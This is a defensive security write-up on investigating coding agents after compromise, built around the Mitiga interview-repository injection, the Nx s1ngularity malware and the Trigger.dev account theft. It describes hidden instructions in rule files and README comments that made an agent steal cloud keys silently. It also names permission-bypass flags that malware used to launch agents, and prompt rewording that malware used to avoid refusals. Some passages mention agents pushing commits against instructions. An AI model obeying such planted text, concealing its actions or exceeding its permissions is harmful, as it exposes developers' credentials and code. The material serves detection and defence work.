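# Detecting stolen credentials, persistence and unauthorized repository changes after a coding agent is compromised

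## What a compromised coding agent leaves behind and which records show it

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or GitHub Copilot, is an AI system that reads and edits code and runs commands for a developer, either on the developer's machine or on a provider's servers. After an intruder takes control of an agent or the machine it runs on, investigators look for credentials that somebody else has used, changes that let the intruder back in, and code that nobody approved, as they would after any break-in. Older malware leaves the same kinds of traces, but they are harder to interpret here because a coding agent also produces many of them during ordinary work.

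*The Take-Home Test* (June 2026), by the cloud security company Mitiga, describes an attack that used a repository containing no malware. A developer received the repository as a programming test for a fake job interview. It had a working front end, a back end and full documentation, but it also contained instructions for a coding agent in files that agents read by default: Cursor's rules folder, CLAUDE.md (where projects leave guidance for Claude Code) and the README, in comments that are hidden when it is displayed as a web page. The developer opened the repository in Cursor with auto-run on, which lets the agent run commands without asking for approval each time, and asked how to run the project locally.

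The agent read the planted instructions at 14:02:11 UTC. Twenty-nine seconds later it read the file where Amazon's command-line tool keeps access keys. It then asked Amazon which account the key belonged to, read the list of Kubernetes clusters, listed the company's cloud infrastructure and searched the project for more secrets. At 14:04:02 it sent what it had collected to the attacker's server through a tool connection defined in the repository's settings. This took 1 minute 51 seconds and set off no endpoint alert. The instructions also told the agent not to mention what it was doing, so the developer saw little of it.

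The stolen key was long-lived and belonged to a service account of the build system, which tests and releases code. Cleaning the workstation did not affect it. Mitiga says the holder of such a key could, with enough permissions, create more keys, add users and roles, and alter the build pipeline, but it describes no specific later use. An investigator who examined only the laptop would have found a few commands that developers type every day, and might have closed the case while the key still worked.

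### What the agent can reach, and under whose name

A coding agent on a workstation runs with the developer's permissions because the developer starts it, so it can open any file the developer can. When it runs Git or a cloud provider's command-line tool, the tool finds and uses the developer's credentials, and GitHub or Amazon receives a valid request from the developer's account. In this arrangement, the agent has no identity of its own and can reach the same workstation, editor, repositories, build systems and cloud accounts as the developer.

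The agent also adds new things to steal. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) mapped what four agents keep on disk. The login files of Codex and Claude Code may hold access tokens and the refresh tokens used to extend access when those expire. A thief with a valid access token may be able to impersonate the developer's agent session. Saved conversations contain internal addresses, file paths and sometimes passwords that came up in a prompt. Agents also need keys for the databases and services they call, and people often leave these in poorly protected configuration files for convenience, according to MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration*.

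### Three routes to compromise

Mitiga's case is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts hostile instructions in content that the agent reads. It works because a language model receives the developer's request and the project's text in one stream and can't reliably separate them. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put 314 such instructions into rule files and gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot normal coding tasks. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The agents searched for cloud keys, created user accounts and installed scheduled jobs that would outlast the session. The percentages are out of date because the models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were from 2025, but the list of actions is still a fair guide to what a hijacked agent can do.

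A poisoned package or editor extension is ordinary malicious code that runs beside the agent with the same permissions. It can copy the agent's tokens, change its settings or start the agent itself, all without manipulating the model. Some attacks fall between ordinary malicious code and manipulation of the model. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined code in a repository that runs after the developer has marked the project as trusted but before they have typed anything.

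An intruder can also hijack the account that controls the agent, either at the agent's provider or at the code host, and give the agent tasks. The developer's machine may hold no trace of this.

How the agent was compromised determines where an investigator should look first. After a prompt injection, the saved session may contain both the hostile text and the agent's commands, and the commands descend from the agent's process. A poisoned package's commands usually descend from the package installer or the editor, and the saved session may be empty. If an account was hijacked, the evidence is on a third party's servers.

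*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million public GitHub issues, comments and pull requests (proposed code changes) for text that the website hides from human readers but an agent receives in full. It confirmed 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. The most common aim, in 19 of them, was to steal the agent's secrets, such as its environment variables or the token an automated job uses to act on the repository. More than half of the 43 addressed a specific agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorts new issues. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had read its setup beforehand.

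Nakibly and Babo then replayed all 43 against five recent models with dummy tools. Four models carried out none of them. The smallest and fastest, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, carried out eight in whole or in part, including four of the 19 that sought secrets. These rates are far below what Liu and colleagues measured, but the two tests differ in more than the age of the models. Liu and colleagues used rule files, which count as project guidance, whereas an issue comes from a stranger. The replay also judged only each model's first response. The count of 43 is a minimum, because the census left out agent instruction files, one of the places Mitiga's attacker used, and covered only public items, while the interview repository went out by private invitation.

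Automated detection was also unreliable in the study. Before manual review, a language model had labeled 1,019 items as attacks. Reviewers upheld only 32 of those and found the other 11 attacks among items the model had put in a milder category.

### Credential misuse, persistence and repository changes

However the agent was compromised, the evidence falls into three groups. Credential misuse covers stealing a secret and using a stolen one. Persistence is any change that lets an intruder's code or access survive a restart, a logout or a partial cleanup. Unauthorized repository changes include new commits, altered workflows (automated jobs that the code host runs, often with access to secrets) and force-pushes, which replace a branch's history instead of adding to it.

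Security teams usually describe such traces with ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques from the US research organization MITRE. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 has been current since October 13. These entries fit best:

| Family | Typical trace | ATT&CK techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Credential misuse | A process reads key files; a token works from an unfamiliar network | Credentials In Files (T1552.001); Application Access Token (T1550.001); Cloud Accounts (T1078.004) |
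| Persistence | A new scheduled job, startup item or cloud key | Cron (T1053.003); Registry Run Keys / Startup Folder (T1547.001); Additional Cloud Credentials (T1098.001) |
| Unauthorized repository changes | An altered workflow, or a release with code that nobody reviewed | Poisoned Pipeline Execution (T1677); Compromise Software Supply Chain (T1195.002) |

The fit is loosest for repositories, where the techniques describe what a change is for more than the change itself.

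None of this is specific to AI. MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) covers the theft of passwords and keys from files, and its examples include Emotet and TrickBot, banking trojans from the 2010s. The list now also includes Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages; a credential stealer from the criminal group TeamPCP that checks more than 50 file locations; and a spying campaign whose operators used Claude Code to extract certificates. The files are in the same places as before, and an attacker still has to read them. To detect the theft of cloud keys, MITRE suggests looking for a process that reads the key file, followed by a request for cloud access.

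Context is less useful for spotting malicious behavior when the program is a coding agent. Security software considers a program's signature and reputation, and whether its behavior is unusual for that machine. Cursor is signed and popular, and it routinely reads configuration files. *When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, examines one week of Windows data from June 2026, focusing on rules that blocked something an agent started. Credential access accounted for 56% of the hits, counted by machine. In one case, a browser-automation add-on for Claude Code decrypted stored browser data, almost certainly for a harmless purpose. In another, Codex tried to download Python from its official site with a Windows certificate tool that intruders often use, then switched to a different built-in downloader when the security software blocked the attempt. Cursor also tried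 to write a script into the startup folder, and Sophos could not establish why.

Rules written for intruders fired on agents that were probably doing their job, but in Mitiga's case no rule fired on an agent that was stealing a production key. Sophos would tune some rules and keep others, because certain actions are risky whoever performs them. That seems right for startup folders and browser passwords, which a coding agent rarely needs. It helps less with cloud keys, because deploying code to the cloud often requires them.

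An unauthorized commit is reason to investigate, but it does not prove a break-in, because a coding agent can make one with no intruder involved. Users' complaints in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) include such cases, in which agents committed and pushed code against explicit instructions.

An indicator of compromise is a specific trace of a known attack, such as a file hash, a server address or a repository name. A match is strong evidence and easy to search for, but only after somebody has found and published the trace, and the attacker can change it in minutes. In the interview case, a hash would have been almost useless because rewording one sentence of the planted text changes the hash. The collecting server's address would have been more useful, for as long as the attacker kept using it.

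A behavioral indicator is a pattern of activity that suggests an intrusion regardless of the tool used, such as an account cloning hundreds of repositories in minutes. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* is one such rule. It flags AI programs that open files that commonly hold credentials. Rules like this don't require prior knowledge of the attacker, but they do depend on knowing what activity is normal, which coding agents have been changing. A canary token avoids this problem because it is a decoy credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use.

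### Why a stolen token outlasts the cleanup

Most secrets in a developer environment are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them because the service checks only that the token or key is valid. A common example is the personal access token, which a developer creates on GitHub so that scripts and tools can act as their account, within limits the developer chooses. It may stay valid for months. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1550.001 Application Access Token* notes that a second login factor gives no protection, because the token is used after login, and that changing the password may leave the token working.

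Reinstalling the laptop therefore does not disable or replace a stolen credential, which has to be revoked or rotated at the service that issued it. Revoking a credential disables it, and rotating it also replaces it with a new one so that legitimate jobs keep running.

With short-lived identity tokens, a build job doesn't need to store a permanent cloud key that an intruder could steal. The job receives a signed token stating which repository and workflow it belongs to, and the cloud provider checks the signature and issues credentials that commonly expire within hours. Mitiga recommends this for build systems, and single sign-on for people. An intruder who steals the temporary credentials can still use them until they expire, and with enough permissions can create a permanent key or a new user in that time. These remain after the stolen credentials expire, so an investigator also has to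 check what the intruder created with them.

### Five records and how far to trust them

Endpoint telemetry is the record of processes, files and network connections that security software collects on a machine. Its most useful part is process ancestry, the chain of programs that started a given program, which shows whether Cursor or a package installer launched a command. In an example from Sysdig, a security company, the developer saw a single response while the Linux kernel recorded 64 program launches. Telemetry does not record why an agent ran a command, and encryption usually hides what left the machine. Products also often skip most file reads because there are so many. Mitiga's agent read the key file with a terminal command, which starts a process and can leave an event, but an agent using its built-in file reader might have left none.

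An intruder with only the developer's rights usually cannot alter events already sent to a central server. One with administrator rights may be able to stop the collection, leaving a gap in the record. This kind of sabotage is common enough that, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, ATT&CK now treats Defense Impairment as its own category.

An audit log is a service's own record of which account did what, when and sometimes from where. The code host's log is the main evidence that a stolen GitHub token was used, since it can show clones, pushes, new keys and changed permissions. It cannot show how the thief got the token, or whether a person or an agent made a request that came from the developer's own machine. The log is stored on the host's servers, so someone who controls only the laptop cannot alter it. An intruder with an organization owner's rights could weaken future logging,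 for example by stopping the copy that goes to the security team. Hosts keep entries for a limited period, and they often delete records of clones well before records of administrative changes.

Cloud audit logs do the same job for Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts. MITRE's *Behavioral Detection Strategy for Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2025) recommends checking CloudTrail, Amazon's log, for requests for temporary credentials that do not match an account's normal activity, including requests from unexpected regions. It also suggests comparing where a token was created with where it was used. In the interview case, reading the key file left no record in the cloud. But the agent also asked Amazon which account the key belonged to, and CloudTrail records such calls with the sender's network address. That entry would have shown the developer's usual address, while any later use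 from the attacker's own machine would have shown a different one. Reads of individual stored files are often missing because customers have to turn on that logging and pay for it. An intruder with broad permissions can stop the detailed log or delete its stored copies, but Amazon separately keeps 90 days of administrative events that customers cannot edit.

The Git history is the best record of what changed in the code. Each commit has an identifier calculated from its contents and from the commit before it, so altering an old commit visibly changes every identifier after it. The identifiers don't establish who made a change, because the committing machine supplies the author's name. Git also doesn't record who read or cloned a repository. Anyone with write access can discard commits with a force-push unless the host's settings forbid it, and the evidence then survives only in other people's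 copies, in the host's logs and, for a while, in the host's storage. An investigator should save an untouched clone before anyone repairs the branch.

Of the five, the agent's own session records come closest to explaining why something happened. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant designed much like a coding agent, by comparing disk images taken before and after each action. The saved transcripts contained the user's messages, every tool call with its arguments and result, and in some cases a summary of the model's reasoning. They also included material that the user had not seen on screen. If Cursor's records work the same way, the instruction to keep quiet in Mitiga's case would have hidden the theft from the developer but not from a later examiner.

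However, OpenClaw did not store the full text the model was given when it made a decision, and identical requests did not always leave identical traces, so rerunning a request cannot establish what happened. The transcripts are also plain files in the user's home folder. Any program with the developer's rights can edit or delete them, which makes them the easiest of the five records to falsify. Investigators can check them against the assistant's separate runtime log. Gruber and Hilgert treat a tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript as a sign of tampering. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours, so investigators have to make this comparison quickly.

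A copy of the records on another machine is a better safeguard. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the software company gave hundreds of developers an agent and then realized that it had no record of what the agent did. Its engineers wrote a short script and attached it to Cursor's hooks, which are commands that run automatically when certain events occur. The script records every tool call, and software already on the laptops sends the records to a central database, which has collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines since May. An intruder on the laptop could still disable the script, but could not erase records already sent. The agent's provider may also have a copy. According to *FALC* (2026), a framework for investigating AI systems, providers may log requests and responses and typically keep usage and billing records. Billing records contain little of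 the content, but they would show a burst of activity at three in the morning even if the intruder had wiped the laptop.

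## Malware that used coding agents to find secrets (Nx, August 2025)

Nx is a free tool for building and testing large JavaScript projects. Developers download it several million times a week from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On August 26, 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx on npm. They contained a credential stealer that was ordinary except for one new step, in which it had any coding agents it found on the machine search the disk for files worth stealing. Most reports call the attack s1ngularity, after the names of the repositories where the stolen data appeared.

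The attacker got in through Nx's own automation. On August 21, the team merged a workflow that checked pull request titles and executed any command they contained. They removed it from the main branch the next day, but older branches still had it. On August 24, the attacker opened a pull request, apparently against one of those branches, and used the workflow's permissions to run an altered release workflow that sent out the team's npm publishing token. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's postmortem for the team, reports that the attacker then deleted the branches and workflow runs. GitHub's audit log kept its entries, and the team found them on August 27, after someone pointed out the malicious commit.

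The first malicious version went up at 22:32 UTC on August 26. A user opened a GitHub issue about it at 00:30 the next day, according to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025). Two more malicious versions followed at 00:37, and the team first noticed the issue at 01:58. npm removed the main package's malicious versions at 02:44, a little over four hours after the first one appeared. The team could tell that the releases had not come from its build system because they lacked provenance, a signed statement of a package's origin, but npm does not require provenance to install a package.

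### What the malware had the agents do

An npm package can run a script as soon as it is installed. The script in the malicious packages, telemetry.js, exited immediately on Windows. On macOS and Linux, it tried to start Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, each with the option that turns off its permission prompts. It passed them instructions to find interesting files and list the paths in /tmp/inventory.txt.

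The script then worked without the agent. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) describes how it opened each listed file and copied the contents. The script also collected the environment variables, npm's settings file and the developer's GitHub token, which it obtained by running GitHub's own command-line tool.

An attacker who uses an agent for the search can describe the target files in plain language and let the agent decide how to find them. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, says this makes the malware more flexible and may help it escape detection, but also gives it more ways to fail. The attacker was still experimenting with the request during the two hours of publishing. One version asked for cryptocurrency wallets and key files. Another told the agent that it was carrying out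 an authorized penetration test, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals. The last versions described the task as a file search.

Some victims had no Nx project but did have Nx Console, an editor extension. Intruders did not compromise the extension itself until 2026, but in August 2025 it fetched the latest version of Nx when the editor started, to check the version number, so opening VS Code that evening was enough to run the malware.

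### An installer that starts an agent

In *s1ngularity*, Kurmi (2025) ran one of the malicious versions in a monitored GitHub build job and recorded the processes it started. The npm install command started Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Node ran telemetry.js, which started the GitHub tool to fetch a token. The monitor also flagged calls to GitHub's API, which installing a package does not normally require.

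On a machine with Claude Code, the agent would also appear as a child of telemetry.js. Developers start agents from a terminal or an editor, and an installation script probably has no good reason to start one, especially with permission prompts off. A defender can therefore write a narrow rule that raises an alarm when a known coding agent starts with an argument such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions` (Claude Code), `--yolo` (Gemini) or `--trust-all-tools` (Amazon Q) and has a package installation among its ancestor processes. The rule has to check beyond the agent's immediate parent, which is Node running telemetry.js, because the install command is further up the process tree.

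Published rules mostly cover only half of this pattern. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* (2026), written ten months after the attack, matches the arguments for five agents, not including Amazon Q, but sets no condition on the parent process. Elastic rates it medium severity and labels its noise as high because some developers and build jobs use these options every day. A separate Elastic rule looks for alerts that descend from a package installation and rates them critical. Splunk's *Linux Auditd AI CLI Permission Override Activated* matches Claude Code and Gemini, but it is disabled by default and reads only Linux logs, while 85% of the infected systems that GitGuardian (2025) examined were Macs.

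Matching on arguments triggers the alert before the agent has done anything, as Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) point out in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*. They also found that agents are hard to recognize. Gemini CLI, for instance, runs as a script inside Node, so a rule that checks only the program's name detects only Node.

Even a perfect version of this rule would have missed the victims without an agent, who were at least half of the total. A rule that detects an installer starting the GitHub tool to print a token would have caught more. The malware uploaded the stolen secrets only when it could get a token that way, so the rule would have matched every victim whose secrets appeared on GitHub. With either rule, the security software would have to block the process, because an analyst who read the alert ten minutes later would probably find the upload complete.

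### The traces, in order

The inventory file appeared first, in the machine's temporary folder. Only the developer or the company's endpoint software could see it there, so at this point the victim could notice the attack before anyone else. Endpoint telemetry would include the file's creation if the product collects such events. The maintainers told users to look for the file and to consider themselves affected if they found it. Its absence proves little, because machines without an agent never had the file, most machines with an agent didn't either, and many systems empty the temporary folder at restart.

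The malware made a restart more likely by adding a shutdown command to the startup files of bash and zsh, which run whenever a terminal opens. The next terminal window asked for the user's password and, if the developer typed it, the machine switched off. Kurmi lists this under persistence and sabotage. The added line survives a restart but gives the intruder no way back in, so sabotage is the better word. This was also the one trace that a developer without security software could hardly miss, possibly before any outsider had opened the stolen data. Endpoint telemetry may record changes to the startup files, but legitimate installers also edit them, so an investigator needs to read the added line.

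The malware then used the stolen token to create a public repository in the victim's own account, named s1ngularity-repository, sometimes with -0 or -1 at the end. The repository held one file, results.b64, which contained the stolen data in an encoding that anyone can reverse. GitHub recorded the creation in the account's security log as a `repo.create` event, which the account holder could read immediately. But everyone else could see the repository just as soon, and companies that monitor GitHub's public activity were watching for such repositories while most victims were not.

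Employers had more trouble detecting the leak because the repositories often belonged to employees' personal accounts, which an organization's audit log does not cover. GitHub disabled the repositories at about 09:00 UTC on August 27. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) estimates that they were exposed for around eight hours, long enough for the attacker and others to download everything. Disabling the repositories also removed them from search results, so a victim who searched the next day found nothing. The Nx team had opened issues in the leaked repositories to warn their owners, but the warnings rarely reached the right people. Wiz contacted more than 50 large affected organizations, and the vast majority said they had not heard about the leak before.

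Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid on the morning of August 28, a day after GitHub had hidden the repositories, and almost 80% were still valid on the evening of August 29. Gooding and colleagues note that a developer can revoke a token issued to GitHub's command-line tool only by withdrawing the tool's authorization in the account settings. GitHub itself had revoked most of the tokens by the evening of August 30, when about 5% were still valid.

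That was too late to prevent the next stage. From about 16:00 UTC on August 28 until 02:00 the next morning, an attacker used the tokens to rename private repositories to s1ngularity-repository plus five random letters and make them public. If an organization owned the repository, its audit log recorded the visibility change as a `repo.access` event. GitGuardian believes the renaming came first, so the owner of a single repository would have had a few moments' notice at most.

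An organization with many repositories had more time to respond. The attacker's script handled one repository at a time, and Wiz counted about 5,500 affected in ten hours, or roughly nine a minute. One organization had more than 700 affected. If the script processed them in a single run at that pace, it took over an hour, and an alarm on the first few could have protected most of the rest. The audit log also recorded signs that outsiders could not see: access through the anonymity network Tor, requests from a generic Python client, and one user cloning many repositories in a short time.

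Making the repositories private again did not always end the exposure. Kurmi reports that attackers had also copied some of them into the compromised users' accounts, where the copies could remain after the organization secured the originals.

On the evening of August 31, two compromised accounts published more than 500 repositories belonging to one organization. This time the repository names ended in _bak, and the word S1ngularity appeared only in the description.

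### Two sets of counts

Wiz and GitGuardian both collected the leaked data and counted victims independently.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets published in new repositories, from August 26 | Over 1,700 users; over 2,000 secrets | 1,346 repositories, 1,079 of them with secrets; 2,349 secrets |
| Private repositories made public, August 28–29 | At least 480 accounts; over 6,700 repositories | 10,767 repositories; 82,901 secrets in 2,399 of them |
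| One organization's code published, from August 31 | 2 accounts; over 500 repositories | No count |
| Victims with an AI tool installed | About 50% | 33% |
| Result of the AI search | Stolen files in under a quarter of cases | Inventory file written on 95 of 366 systems |

For the new repositories, Wiz counted affected users, while GitGuardian counted the repositories themselves. A user who ran the malware twice could have two repositories, so GitGuardian's count should be higher. It is lower because GitGuardian published it within about a day, while the attack was still producing victims. GitGuardian saw new leaks that afternoon, more than ten hours after npm had removed the packages, presumably from copies already on developers' machines. The two companies' totals for secrets look close, but Wiz describes its secrets as verified, while only about half of GitGuardian's still worked when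 it tested them.

GitGuardian reported 10,767 private repositories on August 29, when Wiz had counted about 5,500. Wiz's later total was only a little over 6,700, so timing does not explain the gap. GitGuardian used GitHub's public event feed, which has an entry for every repository that becomes public, including any that disappear soon afterwards. A count based on finding the repositories would miss some of those. The attackers' extra copies may also have been included in one total and not the other. Neither company has explained the difference, so "between 6,700 and 10,800" is fairer than either number.

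The share of victims with an AI tool is uncertain for a similar reason. The upload included whatever the agents had printed, so outsiders could study their answers, but analysts still had to decide what counted as an installed tool. They might disagree about whether to count an agent with no login or no credit left. In Wiz's sample, most of the tools were Claude. About 15% of victims had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q.

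Only Wiz gives a refusal rate. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, Amazon Q (which uses Claude models) behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. GitGuardian reports that 271 of its 366 systems never wrote the inventory file and suggests that many of the agents had refused. Wiz also attributes failures to expired credit, missing credentials and a Claude Code warning that the user had to accept first. Gemini's default restriction to the project folder stopped nearly a quarter of its runs. Many of the searches that ran covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

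The agents therefore added little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the more than 20,000 files taken through the AI search, compared with more than 2,000 secrets overall. The malware's ordinary code had already taken the valuable items from their usual places. These results are for the models and default settings of August 2025. An attacker with a better prompt could expect more from a current agent that complied with it.

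### From a developer's token to a cloud administrator

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an infection at one company. A developer there opened an editor with Nx Console, and the malware published the developer's GitHub token in a repository named s1ngularity-repository-1. Wiz links the "-1" suffix to the last two malicious versions, so the infection probably happened between their release at 00:37 UTC and their removal at 02:44.

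Somebody used the token against the company's GitHub account later the same day. Two days after the infection, an intruder that Google tracks as UNC6426 began exploring the account. The intruder ran Nord Stream, a tool that extracts secrets from build systems by adding workflows, and obtained the credentials of a GitHub service account.

The company's GitHub jobs used short-lived identity tokens, which Mitiga recommends, to get temporary Amazon credentials. But Amazon relied on GitHub to identify the job requesting them, and UNC6426 could now run jobs. On the third day, UNC6426 used the service account to obtain temporary credentials for the role that deployed the company's infrastructure.

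That role could create other roles. UNC6426 used it to deploy a CloudFormation stack, a set of resources that Amazon creates automatically from a template. The stack served only to create a new role with Amazon's full administrator policy attached. UNC6426 thus had administrator access less than 72 hours after the developer opened the editor. It used the new role to read stored files, decrypt application keys, and shut down production servers and databases. It also renamed all the company's internal repositories in the s1ngularity style and made them public.

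The company noticed on the third day and removed the intruder quickly. Google Cloud does not name the signal that gave the intrusion away, though by the end there were several that no one could have overlooked. The useful ones came earlier:

- On the first day, the company's token was in a public repository. Someone monitoring for leaks could have revoked it before UNC6426 arrived.
- On the second day after the infection, workflows that nobody had reviewed were running in the company's repositories and reading secrets.
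- On the third day, an unfamiliar caller used the build identity. Amazon's log can show which repository and branch a job came from, and this is a better check than the network address, because a malicious workflow may run on the same GitHub machines as a real one.
- Soon afterwards, the deployment role created a new role and gave it the administrator policy.

Google Cloud says the last of these should have triggered an immediate high-priority alert, which seems right. Deployment systems routinely create roles, so people would soon ignore an alert on every new one, but a build job has very little reason to grant administrator rights. The company could also have prevented this step. Google Cloud advises letting a deployment account update existing stacks but not create new ones, and requiring a second person to approve any new role.

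The new role is a form of persistence because it outlasts the temporary credentials used to create it. Each stage of the intrusion added to what the company had to revoke. On the first day, canceling one developer's token would have been enough. Two days later, the company also needed to replace the service account's credentials. After the third day, cleaning up GitHub alone would have left the attacker with an administrator role in the cloud.

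### What the repository name could find

For the first few days, the repository name `s1ngularity-repository` was a strong indicator of compromise. It was unusual enough to produce almost no false matches, defenders could search for it in both the personal security log and the organization's audit log, and its suffix could help date an infection. Anyone could also search GitHub for it until GitHub disabled the first batch of these repositories, after which only the logs were reliable.

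Searching for the repository name could find only thefts that had reached the stage of creating or renaming a repository. On machines without GitHub's tool, the malware never created one, although it had gathered secrets and might have left them on the disk. UNC6426 renamed its victim's repositories only at the end, when it already had administrator access, so a search of the organization's audit log the day before would have found nothing. A repository with that name was in the developer's account from the first day, but the employer was unlikely to look there.

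The attacker changed only a few characters in the repository names, but a search for names containing "s1ngularity" would have missed all 500 of the _bak repositories. A search of descriptions would have caught them. Sysdig has a rule that reports any new public repository, whatever its name. Wiz recommends searching audit logs for `org_credential_authorization.deauthorize` events from "github-staff", which affected organizations could find after GitHub revoked the leaked tokens. These events arrived days late, but they pointed to compromised accounts whose repositories had never changed.

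The method reappeared in early 2026, when attackers compromised the editor extension for Trivy, a security scanner, in the OpenVSX marketplace. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026) describes code that used local coding agents to collect and send out sensitive information. According to VPN Central's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack*, the first malicious version sent its results by email and messaging services, so there was no repository for defenders to find, and the second pushed them to a repository called posture-report-trivy.

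A rule that matched the agents' arguments could still have caught the extension, since it also started the agents with permissive options. A rule that required a package installation among the ancestor processes would have missed it, because the agents' parent process was the editor, where many developers normally start them.

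## A stolen GitHub account in the audit log (Trigger.dev, November 2025)

In November 2025, an intruder used a Trigger.dev engineer's stolen GitHub account for 17 hours before anyone noticed. The company, whose software runs background jobs for other developers' applications, later published a timeline based largely on GitHub's audit log. The timeline is precise enough to work out when simple alarms would have gone off. Trigger.dev does not mention a coding agent, but a hijacked agent on the engineer's laptop would have left the same kinds of entries in the log.

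Like the Nx attack, the break-in began with a malicious npm package. It carried version 2.0 of the Shai-Hulud worm, which adds itself to a victim's packages if it finds an npm publishing token. The first infected packages appeared at 04:11 UTC on November 24. At about 20:27 that evening, a Trigger.dev engineer in Germany ran an install command while trying out a new project. The package started a background process and let the installation finish normally. The process then used TruffleHog, a legitimate tool for finding exposed secrets, to search the laptop for tokens and keys.

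Trigger.dev never found out which package was responsible, partly because the engineer may have deleted the project before the investigation. TruffleHog's cache folder and downloaded archive were still on the laptop.

### Seventeen hours in the account

The intruder first used the account at 22:36:50, from the United States, and made 73 clones by 22:39. Three more waves brought the total to about 300 clones by 23:04. At 23:32:59, requests began arriving from India, and for a minute or two the account was being used to clone repositories from both countries at once. Trigger.dev concludes that a single attacker was using several VPNs or servers. That is plausible, but two people with the same token would have left the same log entries.

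Cloning resumed at 02:56, and the night's activity ended at 05:32. In all, the company counted 669 clones, 527 from the US and 142 from India. The total probably includes duplicates. The first wave from each country consisted of exactly 73 clones, which suggests that the intruder cloned the same list of repositories more than once.

The engineer started work at 09:08 the next morning. From 09:10 to 09:17, the intruder, connecting from the US, fetched new commits, apparently to follow the engineer's work. The engineer reviewed code and ran build jobs until 15:08 without noticing anything.

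At 15:27:35, the intruder began overwriting branches with force-pushes, which destroyed the visible history of 199 branches in 16 repositories within ten minutes. The intruder also closed 42 pull requests, a dozen of them within three seconds. Each new commit had the message "init" and a forged author, Linus Torvalds, but GitHub's notifications attributed the pushes to the engineer's account.

Those notifications went to a Slack channel, and a team member who happened to be watching saw them arriving rapidly at about 15:32. The team removed the account from the company's GitHub organization about four minutes later. The intruder closed the last pull request at 15:37:13, so the removal probably took effect slightly later than the 15:36 listed in the timeline.

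The dwell time was just under 17 hours from the first use of the account, or 19 hours from the infection of the laptop. Cloning had produced no notifications because it changes nothing in a repository, so an intruder who left after the first night might have gone unnoticed. Trigger.dev found no other victim of the worm that had suffered this kind of vandalism, and thinks someone may have done it manually in addition to the automated theft.

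### What GitHub's audit log holds

An organization's owners can read its audit log on GitHub's website. Each entry shows details including the account, action, repository, time and country, according to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*. For actions taken outside the website, the entry also shows how the account authenticated. Owners can search for every action taken with a particular access token, which is useful when a developer has several tokens and nobody knows which one the thief has.

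GitHub logs clones as Git events, a category with three types: `git.clone`, `git.fetch` (downloading new commits to an existing copy) and `git.push`. It keeps these events for seven days, compared with 180 days for most of the log. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*, the web interface does not show them. An owner who opened the log on the website during the night of November 24 would have seen none of the clones.

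Reading Git events requires the REST API (an interface for programs), an exported file or a continuous stream. GitHub announced the API and export in *Audit Log Git events and REST API are generally available* (2021) for customers of Enterprise Cloud, its plan for larger companies. Trigger.dev does not name its plan, but it evidently had access to these events.

Even with access, the record is incomplete. GitHub leaves out Git operations started in the browser or through its API, so merging a pull request on the website changes a branch without adding a `git.push` entry to the export. The documented fields of a push entry include the repository and the token but not the branch or the commit, so an investigator has to look elsewhere to find out what a push replaced.

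Streaming the audit log solves the retention problem because the company stores its own copy. However, GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* says that only the owners of an enterprise account can set it up and that the stream covers only activity from then on, so a company that turns it on after a break-in gets no record of what happened before. API requests are streamed only if the company turns that on separately, and even then the stream includes only those that GitHub considers relevant to security. Entries can also arrive late. An outage on April 1, 2026 delayed new entries by up to 29 minutes, although none were lost (GitHub, 2026).

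GitHub's audit log doesn't show the IP address behind an action by default. GitHub's *Displaying IP addresses in the audit log for your organization* explains how owners can turn addresses on and mentions the legal duties that come with storing them, so privacy is probably the reason. The setting also reveals addresses for existing entries, so an investigator can use it after an attack. It covers only members' actions on private or internal repositories and on other resources that the organization owns. For companies whose staff use personal GitHub accounts, it also excludes sign-ins and anything a member does in their own repositories, according to GitHub's *Displaying IP addresses in the audit log for your enterprise*.

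### When four simple rules would have fired

The rules below are deliberately simple because a good threshold is easy to choose after an attack. All times are UTC, and Germany was an hour ahead.

| Rule | First alarm | Lead over the Slack channel |
|---|---|---|
| One account makes more than 20 clones in five minutes | Before 22:40 | Almost 17 hours |
| One account is active in two distant countries within an hour | 23:32:59 | 16 hours |
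| An account is active outside 08:00–20:00 in its owner's time zone | 22:36:50 | Almost 17 hours |
| An unexpected new repository appears | Unknown, and never in the organization's log | Unknown |

The clone rule is the most convincing because the intruder averaged at least 23 clones a minute in the first wave, faster than any developer works by hand. A new laptop, a backup job or a coding agent told to search all of the company's code could produce a similar burst, though. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes fields that can mark a Copilot agent's session and the person who started it, but clones by an agent on a laptop are not marked this way. These bursts should still be rare enough for someone to ask the developer about each one.

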